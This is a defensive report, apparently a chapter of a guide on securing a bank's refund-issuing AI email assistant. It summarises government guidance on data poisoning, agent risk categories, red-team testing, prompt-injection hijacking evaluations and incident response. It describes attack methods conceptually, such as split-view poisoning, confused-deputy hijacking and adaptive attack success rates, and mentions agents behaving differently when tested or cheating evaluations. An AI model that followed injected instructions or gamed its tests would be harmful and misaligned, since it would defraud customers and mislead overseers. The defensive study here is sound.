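In November 2023, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) summarises the guidelines as covering four stages of a system's life: design, procurement or development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Newer guidance uses much the same stages.

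NSA followed in April 2024 with *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. NSA (2024) intended it mainly for defence contractors and owners of national security systems. It best suits organisations that host a system themselves, so a bank that uses its model over the internet would have to leave parts of the guidance to the supplier. The bank can treat both documents as background, because later guidance is more specific about data and agents.

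### Secure development practices

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) lists practices for writing software with fewer weaknesses. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) add practices specific to AI models in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST publishes as SP 800-218A. This profile needs to be used alongside the SSDF.

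The profile is for companies that train models, companies that build software around them, and buyers. The bank has to read it as both a builder and a buyer, because its IT department wrote the assistant's tools but an outside company supplied the model.

The profile has 48 tasks in four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Some tasks are new for AI. For example, developers should check training data for signs of poisoning before they use it, and store a model's weights separately from its training data. Booth and colleagues also suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights.

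Three of the tasks apply directly to the bank's own engineering. Engineers should log and check all of the model's inputs and outputs (PW.5.1). They should test again whenever someone retrains the model or adds a source of data (PW.8.2), so connecting the document store to the branches' shared folders would require new tests. They should also decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version (RV.2.2), and consider how to carry on without it. For the bank, that means keeping enough trained staff to answer the mail by hand.

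Each task has a priority of high, medium or low, but the ratings help less than they might because 21 of the 48 tasks are high and only five are low. The profile covers development but not deployment or operation, so it does not cover how to supervise an assistant that is already paying refunds. It is based on version 1.1 of the SSDF. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) have since drafted the next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*.

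### Keeping data trustworthy

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends ten practices for protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. Several establish the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it since.

The main tools are hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A digital signature shows who approved a particular version. The bank could use both to keep a false fee schedule out of its document store:

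1. The manager in charge of fees approves the new schedule and signs it.
2. The store saves the schedule's hash and records the change in a log to which people can add entries but from which they cannot delete any.
3. Whenever the assistant looks up a fee, the store recomputes the hash and withholds the document if the two codes differ.

An intruder who edits the schedule would then fail at the third step. The method does not help if the manager signs a schedule that is already wrong, or if someone steals the manager's signing key. It also slows small corrections, because even fixing a typo requires a new signature.

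Training data is harder to protect, because much of it comes from websites that the developers don't control. In "split-view poisoning", an attacker buys expired web addresses that appear in a published list of training material and puts new content there. Anyone who later downloads the material gets the attacker's version. NSA and its partners report that buying enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. The list's compilers can defend against this by publishing a hash of each item, so that downloaders can discard anything that has changed.

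Hashes do not stop "frontrunning", in which an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, leaving volunteers no time to undo the edit. According to an analysis that NSA cites, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order, or hold back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

The bank has no part in training its model. NSA advises organisations in this position to seek assurances from the supplier and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign this while missing 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to compromise a model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. NSA and its partners accept that filtering data on this scale is a "best-effort endeavor". The certificate is still worth requesting,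 mainly because a supplier has to look at its data before signing.

Models can also become less accurate without an attack, through data drift, in which their inputs gradually stop resembling their training data. If the bank takes over a competitor, the assistant will start getting questions about account types it wasn't trained on. NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes in performance suggest drift, while sudden, large ones suggest an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but a backdoor doesn't affect performance until its trigger appears, and an attacker can deliberately work slowly.

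### Five kinds of risk from agents

The guidance closest to the bank's situation is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA, NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on AI agents. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

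| Category | The agencies' scenario | A similar failure at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege: the agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses and approves payments. | The assistant's email account can open every mailbox in the bank |
| Design and configuration: the organisation set the system up insecurely | A customer support agent relies on permissions checked earlier. An attacker gets in through a scheduling add-on and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. | The payment system checks the assistant's permissions each morning instead of at each refund |
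| Behaviour: the agent acts in harmful ways that its owner did not intend | Someone asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them. | The assistant, told to reduce complaints, refunds every fee that a customer complains about |
| Structural: a fault spreads between connected parts | Several agents keep passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. They then accept false results and choose a malicious tool. | The refund tool responds slowly, so the assistant sends the same request again and again |
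| Accountability: nobody can establish why something happened | Several agents approve a payment together, and scattered logs do not show which one made the mistake. | The log shows a refund but not the email that led to it |

The purchasing scenario is an example of the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a trusted program into using its authority for them. The bank's assistant is exposed to this by design, because it can issue refunds and it reads messages from customers, who can't issue refunds themselves.

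The categories overlap. In the purchasing scenario, the agent had too much access, the attacker got in through an outside tool, and the logs looked normal because the payments went out under the agent's own identity. The team can use the five headings to look for gaps, but some incidents will fall under more than one.

### From design to daily operation

The agencies make 108 recommendations covering an agent's life cycle: 14 for design, 34 for development, 23 for deployment and 37 for operation. They wrote the design and development recommendations mainly for companies that build agents, and suggest that buyers use them when choosing a product.

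At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and list it in a register. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the register. Developers should also decide where people can watch, interrupt or undo the agent's work, and avoid relying on a single safeguard.

During development, the agencies want teams to test and attack agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage. An agent should be able to use only tools and versions on an approved list, and should never be able to change its own permissions. Developers also need a way to return to an earlier version that worked. The agencies ask developers to describe each tool to the agent in a standard, neutral format, because models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

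Organisations should deploy an AI agent with little access and autonomy at first, then extend both in stages. The agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. It should have explicit rules about what it must not do, and it should not be able to alter the logs.

Once the agent is in use, its operators should monitor its tool calls and decisions as well as its final answers, and check its permissions at every request. They should limit its computing use to stop runaway tasks. A person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences. The system's designers or operators have to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made that decision itself might be manipulated into skipping approval.

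### Starting with low-risk tasks

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The bank's assistant goes beyond this, since it reads customers' account details and pays out money. Much of the rest of the guidance covers actions with serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, so the agencies evidently expect some readers to go further than they advise. They do not define "low-risk", however, so the bank has to decide for itself which tasks qualify.

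Standards and security tools for AI agents are immature, and the agencies consider current tests too limited to validate an agent's security reliably. Agents may also behave differently when tested, and can act faster than people can monitor them. The agencies therefore want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until the field matures.

Giving an AI product too much access has already caused large-scale harm. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer records. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* reports that they took data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky works for Netskope, a security company that profits from concern about such attacks, and exaggerates by calling the guidance a federal "requirement". But the theft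 supports the agencies' argument for limiting privileges, because the attackers needed only the access that Drift already had.

Precautions also cost money. If employees spent one minute checking each reply before it went out, 20,000 emails a month would take them 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. That could cancel much of the saving that led the bank to buy the assistant. The agencies also ask organisations to consider alternatives, including dropping a task altogether. For example, if most refunds concern one confusing fee, the bank might do better to abolish it.

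If the bank still wants the assistant, it can introduce it in steps:

1. The assistant drafts replies, and employees send them.
2. It answers general questions about fees and opening hours itself, and employees still issue all refunds.
3. It refunds up to $25 without approval.
4. It refunds up to $200 without approval.

The bank should decide beforehand what would justify each step and what would send the assistant back one. Suppose employees check the first 300 refunds of step 3 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300), so the bank can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This holds only for customers like those in the sample, and not for a thief, who will write a kind of email that none of them sent.

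### Five choices for the assistant, and their costs

At step 4, the bank can apply the agencies' advice through five choices, each of which makes something slower or less convenient.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for the assistant | Staff can see which actions were the assistant's and block it without locking anyone else out | Engineers have to maintain another account on each system |
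| Credentials that expire within minutes | A stolen credential soon becomes useless | Refunds stop if the service that issues credentials fails |
| The $200 limit in the payment system | The limit holds whatever the model does | Managers need an engineer to change it |
| Human approval above $200 | A person sees every large refund before the bank pays | Customers wait, overnight if they write in the evening |
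| Logs that the assistant cannot change | Investigators can reconstruct what happened | The bank has another store of customer data to protect |

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft, but attackers can use stolen ones quickly. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. A one-hour credential would leave such an attacker 52 minutes. The bank could instead issue a separate credential for each refund, valid for two minutes and only for that payment. This does not protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant can request a valid credential in the normal way, so the payment system's limits have to cover that case.

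Requiring approval for refunds above $200 works only if the payment system, not the assistant, sends the request to an employee. The system should also add up each customer's recent refunds, or a thief could avoid approval by asking for $150 twice. The employee needs to see the customer's original email and account record, because a hijacked assistant could write a misleading summary. A lower threshold can be less safe if it leaves employees too little time to think. If the bank set it at $20, they might face hundreds of routine requests a week and start approving them without reading them.

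For each refund, the log should record the customer's email, the documents the assistant looked up, the tool call and the payment system's decision. The agencies warn that agents' logs can become very large, but this is a minor problem for a single assistant. Even at one megabyte of log data per email, 20,000 emails a month would take up only 20 gigabytes. Reading the logs costs more than storing them, so the bank could have software pick out unusual cases and an employee check those along with a random sample. In its alert of November 30, 2026, CISA recommended keeping logs on a separate system protected against tampering, according to MeriTalk. An intruder who gets into the assistant's systems then cannot erase the evidence.

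### When a wrong output can move equipment

The operator of a water plant cannot undo a chemical overdose once people have drunk the water, whereas a bank can usually correct a wrong refund the next day. Such plants run on operational technology (OT), computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Banks also have some OT, in door locks, fire alarms and building controls.

CISA and eight other American and foreign agencies published four principles for AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025. The principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Much of this resembles the general guidance, but the agencies add several rules for physical systems.

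The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Language models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies say plants typically use predictive models close to the machinery, for example to detect early signs of a fault, and language models in the business offices. Where AI controls equipment directly, they recommend keeping a person involved, because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it.

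The plant should also send data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection into the plant. If a model needs temperature readings to predict when a generator will fail, the plant can push the readings to a separate network. An attacker who takes over the model then has no connection to the generator.

Every process that uses AI needs a failsafe that returns it to ordinary automation or manual control, and staff who still know how to work that way. CISA and its partners worry that people who rely on AI will lose those skills. They suggest training operators to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own observations, such as the sound or vibration of a machine.

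False alarms are another danger. If a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 checks, a model that detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal checks will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Operators who have inspected ten healthy pumps may ignore the eleventh warning, so the agencies want them to know how often false alarms occur compared with real faults.

These rules make AI slower to introduce and less useful for control. Those drawbacks are easier to justify in a chemical plant than in a customer service department, but the bank can use the same kind of failsafe. If the assistant goes wrong on a Saturday night, the mail should go automatically to a queue for employees.

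### What to ask suppliers

The bank can inspect its own tools, but it depends on the supplier to disclose information about the model. Booth and colleagues suggest a written agreement that states which party is responsible for each security task and how each party will show that it has done its part. CISA's principles for OT list demands to make of suppliers, and most of them suit a bank equally well.

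Suppliers often charge for the use of a model by the token. In 2026, CISA and four allied agencies published guidance on controlling this cost, described in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. In a "denial-of-wallet" attack, someone sends complex requests to run up the victim's bill. In a "denial-of-tokens" attack, someone tries to use up the victim's allowance so that real users get no service. Anyone with an email address could try either attack on the bank.

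| Question for the supplier | Answer that should worry the bank |
|---|---|
| Which model and version does the product use, and where does it run? | "Always the latest one" |
| What do you know about the training data, and will you certify it? | "That is confidential," with no evidence of any checks |
| Do you train models on our customers' emails, and where do you store them? | The contract does not mention it |
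| Will you tell us if you learn that the model gives improper advice or takes inappropriate action? | Only if the law requires it |
| Can we switch off AI features ourselves? | Only by cancelling the product |
| What happens when we reach our usage limit? | The service stops without warning |

The bank should also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used software library, the bank can search its SBOMs and find within minutes which products contain it. CISA's minimum contents for an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software, while a G7 working group has discussed what to add for AI. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers track the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build a model, but only that they consider disclosing where the training data came from.

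A component list is less informative for a model than for ordinary software. It can name a dataset without showing that someone poisoned it, and the bank cannot tell from a model's components how it will behave. Booth and colleagues therefore also want buyers to scan and test a model before using it, and give this task high priority. A bank that uses a model over the internet cannot scan the model's files, so it has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

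A regional bank has little bargaining power over a large AI company, which may offer every customer the same contract. If the supplier will not answer the bank's questions, the bank can choose another supplier or give the assistant fewer permissions. The bank controls those permissions regardless of what the contract says.

### Does the advice need an order of priority?

A fair criticism of the May 2026 guidance is that the agencies make more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. They give "Limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required" the same weight as a proposal to score agents for trustworthiness. A bank with two security engineers could spend months on the scores while its AI assistant still had access to every mailbox. Other guidance shows that ranking is possible. Booth and colleagues rate every task, and the agencies' own advice on tokens sorts uses of AI into three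 tiers, with cyber defence at the top and routine tasks such as drafting emails at the bottom.

The complaint is weaker than it first appears, because the recommendations overlap. Least privilege appears in the advice on both design and operation, and the warning about persuasive tool descriptions appears in the advice on both development and operation. Many other items concern training models or coordinating several agents, which the bank does not do. The agencies also give a partial order, in an appendix of security measures to have in place before introducing agents. These include strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire and a tested plan for incidents. However, the appendix has 18 items and does not rank them either.

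A single ranking of the recommendations would not suit all the agencies' readers, who include companies that develop AI agents and defence organisations that use them. Mondaq advises companies to weigh the recommendations against their other business priorities and risk tolerance. Large companies have staff to do this, but small teams need a simpler rule.

The bank could start with the measures that limit its losses even if an attacker gains full control of the model. Before the assistant handles any real mail, the bank should set up separate accounts with few permissions, limits inside the payment and email systems, logs that the assistant cannot change, and a way to switch the assistant off. Input filters and software that monitors for unusual behaviour can come next, since they will miss some attacks, and the trust scores can be left until later.

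## Testing the safeguards

Before the assistant handles real mail, the bank should test it by attacking it as a thief would. A safeguard that looks sound in the design can fail because an engineer mistyped a limit, or because the model follows an instruction that nobody anticipated. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October 2026 practices for AI agent incidents advise operators to red-team their controls before deployment, using both people and AI systems. Operators should use AI attackers only where an unintended action could not harm critical systems. The bank therefore needs a test copy of the assistant, with invented customers and a payment system that moves no real money.

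### Planning a test

The team can take its test scenarios from the attack path it drew with ATLAS. It picks the attacks that would cost the bank most and names the safeguard that should stop each one. It sets a pass mark before the first trial, because people who have already seen a result tend to find reasons to accept it.

| Scenario | Safeguard under test | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
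| The assistant's account requests a refund of a fee the customer never paid | Fee check in the payment system | A few, sent directly to the payment system | No payments |
| A hostile email asks for the return of a fee the bank was right to charge | Mail filter and model | 300 (30 wordings, 10 times each) | No refunds |
| A hostile email asks for another customer's details | Mail filter, model and the email tool's address rule | 300 (30 wordings, 10 times each) | No details sent |
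| Honest customers ask about fees | Mail filter and model | 1,000 | At least 990 correct replies |

A few trials are enough for the fee check, but testing the model takes many more because its answers vary. The last row is needed because a filter that blocks everything would pass the other tests. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent behind a detection tool called PromptGuard finished only about 16% of its users' real tasks while under attack.

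For each failure, the team keeps the assistant's log entry and adds the model's version, its settings and the resulting loss. The team should also read the logs of some passed tests, because the assistant may seem to have resisted an attack when the refund tool was offline. NIST gives similar advice about models that cheat in evaluations, and suggests using AI tools to help people review the transcripts.

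After fixing a fault, the team runs the whole test set again, because a change that stops one attack may block honest customers or weaken something else. The team also adds new wordings of the attack, since the fix may work only on the old ones.

### NIST's agent-hijacking evaluation

In January 2025, NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment on agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task. The testers used AgentDojo, a free test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It has four simulated environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), each with imitation tools. In every scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, but some of the data the agent reads contains instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious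 task.

The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the Workspace tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, so an attack could not succeed just by fitting the examples. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

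The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests an attacker would not need detailed knowledge of the bank's systems. The testers added malicious tasks that AgentDojo lacked, such as sending out all of a user's cloud files, and the agent often did these too.

The average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%, but it depended heavily on the task. The agent often ran a harmful script but seldom completed a long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The bank should likewise report each scenario separately, because in an average, a high score on harmless mistakes could hide a serious leak of customer data, or the reverse.

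The testers then tried each of the five attacks 25 times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Developers have long since replaced this model, so these percentages don't predict how the bank's assistant would do. The jump from 11% to 81% is still a good reason to distrust any test that uses only published attacks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

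If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A thief who sends 100 emails to an assistant that resists 99% of attacks will therefore probably get a refund.

The same formula shows how little a test can prove about the model. Suppose the bank wants at most a 5% chance that any of 10,000 hostile emails succeeds. Each email's chance of success then has to be below about 1 in 195,000. The team would need nearly 600,000 trials with no successful attack to establish that with 95% confidence. The daily cap in the payment system limits the loss even if the team can't prove the model is this reliable.

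These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. Suppose one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. Sending a randomly chosen wording 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, the same as sending it once, while trying all 100 wordings is certain to succeed. NIST's figures show some of this effect. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, but the average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%. Some attacks evidently had very little chance of working, however often the testers repeated them.

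Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. The bank can lower their chances by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails, though a thief with hundreds of addresses may get round the block.

The bank's 300 trials may therefore be less informative than they seem. If the result depends entirely on the wording, sending 30 wordings ten times each is equivalent to only 30 independent trials. If no attack succeeds, the team can then rule out only success rates above roughly 10%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials. When time is short, the team should add wordings before repetitions.

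### Results since the first evaluation

A public competition has since tested many more attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Its authors came from the security company Gray Swan, several AI developers, and CAISI and its British counterpart. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

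Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at that lowest rate, attackers succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios used to compare the models. However, they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

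Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had worked on the weakest models rarely succeeded against the strongest. An attacker could therefore develop attacks on one model and use them on another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that comparing models in this way can help buyers choose one. The organisers held further rounds up to August 2026 with CAISI as a partner, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection.

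CAISI has also compared models itself. In 2025, according to NIST, it found that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI used HijackEval, a private test in which an agent handles invented emails, calendar events and documents. It collected 31 public attacks, used a development set to choose the best one for each malicious task and route, and measured that attack on a separate test set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

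The testers then used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other downloadable models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one route, so the ranking is tentative. But a buyer who saw only the results for public attacks would have thought GLM-5.2 was immune.

In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Attacks from the public competition had succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but a more capable automated attacker could reliably trick models that had seemed robust. Every model they tested became easier to trick as the attacker improved. The researchers turned off Google's protections outside the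 Gemini models and gave the attacker harmless actions as goals, so the results give little indication of how often a theft would succeed.

The bank can't count on new federal results appearing regularly. The Associated Press reported on November 8, 2026, that CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

### Tools for running the tests

NIST offers *AgentDojo-Inspect*, its improved version of AgentDojo, for free. It connects the original to Inspect, a general program for running AI evaluations. The tools in the Banking environment are simulations, so an engineer would have to add the bank's own refund tool, email tool and limits before the results were much use for judging the assistant.

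MITRE is working on emulation, which tests a system by imitating known attackers' methods. Cunningham and Dotter report that its first scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The team wrote the code as playbooks for Ansible, which automatically runs a written list of set-up steps. Users can choose the model, so a bank could repeat a test after its supplier released a new version. In May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code and to add plugins for Caldera, its software for automating imitation attacks. The chatbot scenarios would cover the hostile email, but the bank would still need its own tests for the payment.

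NIST's newest testing programme has been less useful to the bank so far. NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Participants can submit a model for NIST to test, or a private dataset and task for NIST to test leading models on. NIST keeps the test data hidden so developers can't train on it. But NIST's *AITE Overview* lists only three tasks, none of which concerns security: tuning quantum devices, checking human genetic variants and recognising public safety events in images. Since anyone may propose a dataset, a group of banks could propose one on hostile customer emails.

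### How tests mislead

A large set of attacks can rely on very few techniques. In a study described by Help Net Security, researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. The model trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks. In its worst result, it was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller set. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same tricks. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, but the pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. When a supplier cites thousands of test attacks, the bank should ask how many different techniques they represent.

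Published tests also lose value as developers learn from them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds evaluations with CAISSI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on the test than on the problem it represents (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The bank should keep some of its own attacks private and replace them regularly.

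Testing each case only once can overstate or understate the risk. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested whether models could break into a simulated company network, the two most capable succeeded in six and seven of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed. Either model could easily have failed in a single trial.

Test results can also become outdated when the model or its settings change. In a rerun of the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, though later updates might not bring similar improvements. Kimi K2 was somewhat easier to hijack with its reasoning mode off (35%) than on (30%). CAISI warns that its results for GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers, may differ from those for the version that Z.ai hosts. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the bank should reduce the assistant's permissions until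 it has rerun its tests.

Testers who concentrate on the model can overlook the software around it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's red team attacked real agents for six months. Testing with only hostile emails could miss all four of the faults the team kept finding, which were agents that too many people could use, tools that ran arbitrary code, unrestricted network connections and passwords stored in readable form.

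A supplier's terms may forbid customers from attacking its service, or its monitoring may suspend an account that sends hostile prompts. The bank should get written permission to test, with dates and limits, before it signs the contract. If the supplier refuses, the bank can ask for an outside tester's results, including the model version, the number of attempts and whether the attackers adapted their methods to the model. The bank can still test everything it built itself by bypassing the model, as it does when testing the payment limits.

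## Preparing for incidents

No test can prove that the assistant will resist every hostile email, so the bank has to decide beforehand what its staff will do when one succeeds. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is a complete rewrite of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. It mentions AI only in passing, but most of its advice applies to the assistant.

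### Incident response within the Cybersecurity Framework

The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. A separate team did the work and usually finished within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves many departments, so they spread the work across the CSF's six functions. Preparation falls under Govern, Identify and Protect, and the incident itself falls under Detect, Respond and Recover. Staff should often pass on lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for the final review.

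Nelson and colleagues also rate how much each CSF outcome matters to incident response. They give high priority to backups and to everything under Detect, Respond and Recover. They give keeping logs only medium priority, although they call logs vital to all three functions. The bank should rate its assistant's logs high, because without them nobody can reconstruct what the model read on a particular night.

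The new edition leaves out detailed instructions because they change too often, so organisations have to write their own playbooks, each listing the steps for one kind of incident. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, uses the same six functions and adds examples for AI, including sample playbooks for prompt injection and poisoned document stores.

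### What counts as an incident

SP 800-61 follows federal law in defining an incident as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates the law or an organisation's security policies. Anthropic and Microsoft consider this definition a poor fit for authorised agents.

A refund that a thief obtains with a hostile email still qualifies as an incident, because the thief has no authority and fraud is illegal. But if the assistant misreads the fee schedule and wrongly refunds 40 customers, nobody has attacked the bank, so the security team might conclude that its incident plan doesn't apply. The bank can avoid this by adding its own criterion, such as any payment by the assistant that breaks the refund policy, whatever the cause.

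NIST discussed the problem with more than 400 participants at a workshop in May 2026. At the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The second may be more common. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. But those incidents predate agents like the bank's, and the media may overlook attacks that companies keep quiet. The bank should plan for both categories, especially since staff may not know at first which one they face.

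NIST plans to update SP 800-61 to cover AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a Part A on attacks and a Part B on misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines.

### What to record, and who holds the records

*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services' incident response team sees many customers with no record of prompts, answers, model versions or the steps an agent took. These customers cannot collect this information after an incident.

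Investigators can't rely on repeating the attack. A hostile email that works one time in five has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Asking the assistant why it made a payment doesn't establish the cause, since its answer is only more generated text.

When a supplier hosts the model, the evidence is in two places.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show |
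|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails and the assistant's replies | Bank | Who sent the attack, and whether the assistant disclosed anything |
| The full text sent to the model, and its output | Bank, if its software saves them | What the model was responding to |
| The documents it looked up, in the version it read | Bank | Whether someone had altered a document |
| Tool calls and the payment system's decisions | Bank | What the assistant tried to do and what the limits blocked |
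| Changes to the model or to the supplier's own filters | Supplier | Whether the system changed before the incident |
| Similar attacks on other customers | Supplier | Whether the bank is the only target |

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to cover incident notices, audit rights and access to evidence. The bank's contract should name a contact who answers at night and require the supplier to preserve records on request. Nelson and colleagues note that a provider may spot an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. They advise that the contract state what the provider may share and whether it may shut off a service on its own.

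Keeping complete prompts also creates a privacy problem, which participants raised at the workshop. The bank's logs will contain account details and whatever else customers put in their emails. The bank can limit access to them to a few investigators and delete them after a fixed period.

### Deciding what to switch off

If malware infects an office computer, responders can disconnect it from the network. An AI agent may have permissions on several systems, so disconnecting one machine may not stop it. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, whose talk appears in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), argued that responders must base containment on what the agent has permission to do.

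Saul warns that hasty containment can do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a task may leave other systems with incomplete records, and cutting off a document store may break every service that uses it. He recommends listing the options for each system beforehand, with their cost to the business and the person who may accept that cost. For the assistant, the list might look like this:

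| Option | What it stops | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the payment account | All refunds by the assistant | Customers wait for an employee |
| Withdraw permission to send email | Leaks and wrong advice | Employees have to send every reply |
| Disconnect the document store | Use of altered documents | The assistant may invent fees, so it must stop answering questions about them |
| Return to an earlier model version | Faults that came with the new version | The earlier version may be easier to hijack |
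| Switch the assistant off | Everything | Employees face about 670 emails a day |

Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that organisations may shut down too much if they can't see how far an AI incident extends. The assistant's separate accounts help the bank avoid this, because staff can stop refunds without stopping replies. When staff disable the payment account, they must also stop the service that issues its short-lived credentials.

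In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample responsibility chart, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and legal staff are among those consulted. That is reasonable for a planned shutdown, but a bank that has to reach a lawyer on a Saturday night will lose money while it waits. The duty manager should be able to stop refunds without consulting anyone, since that decision is easy to reverse.

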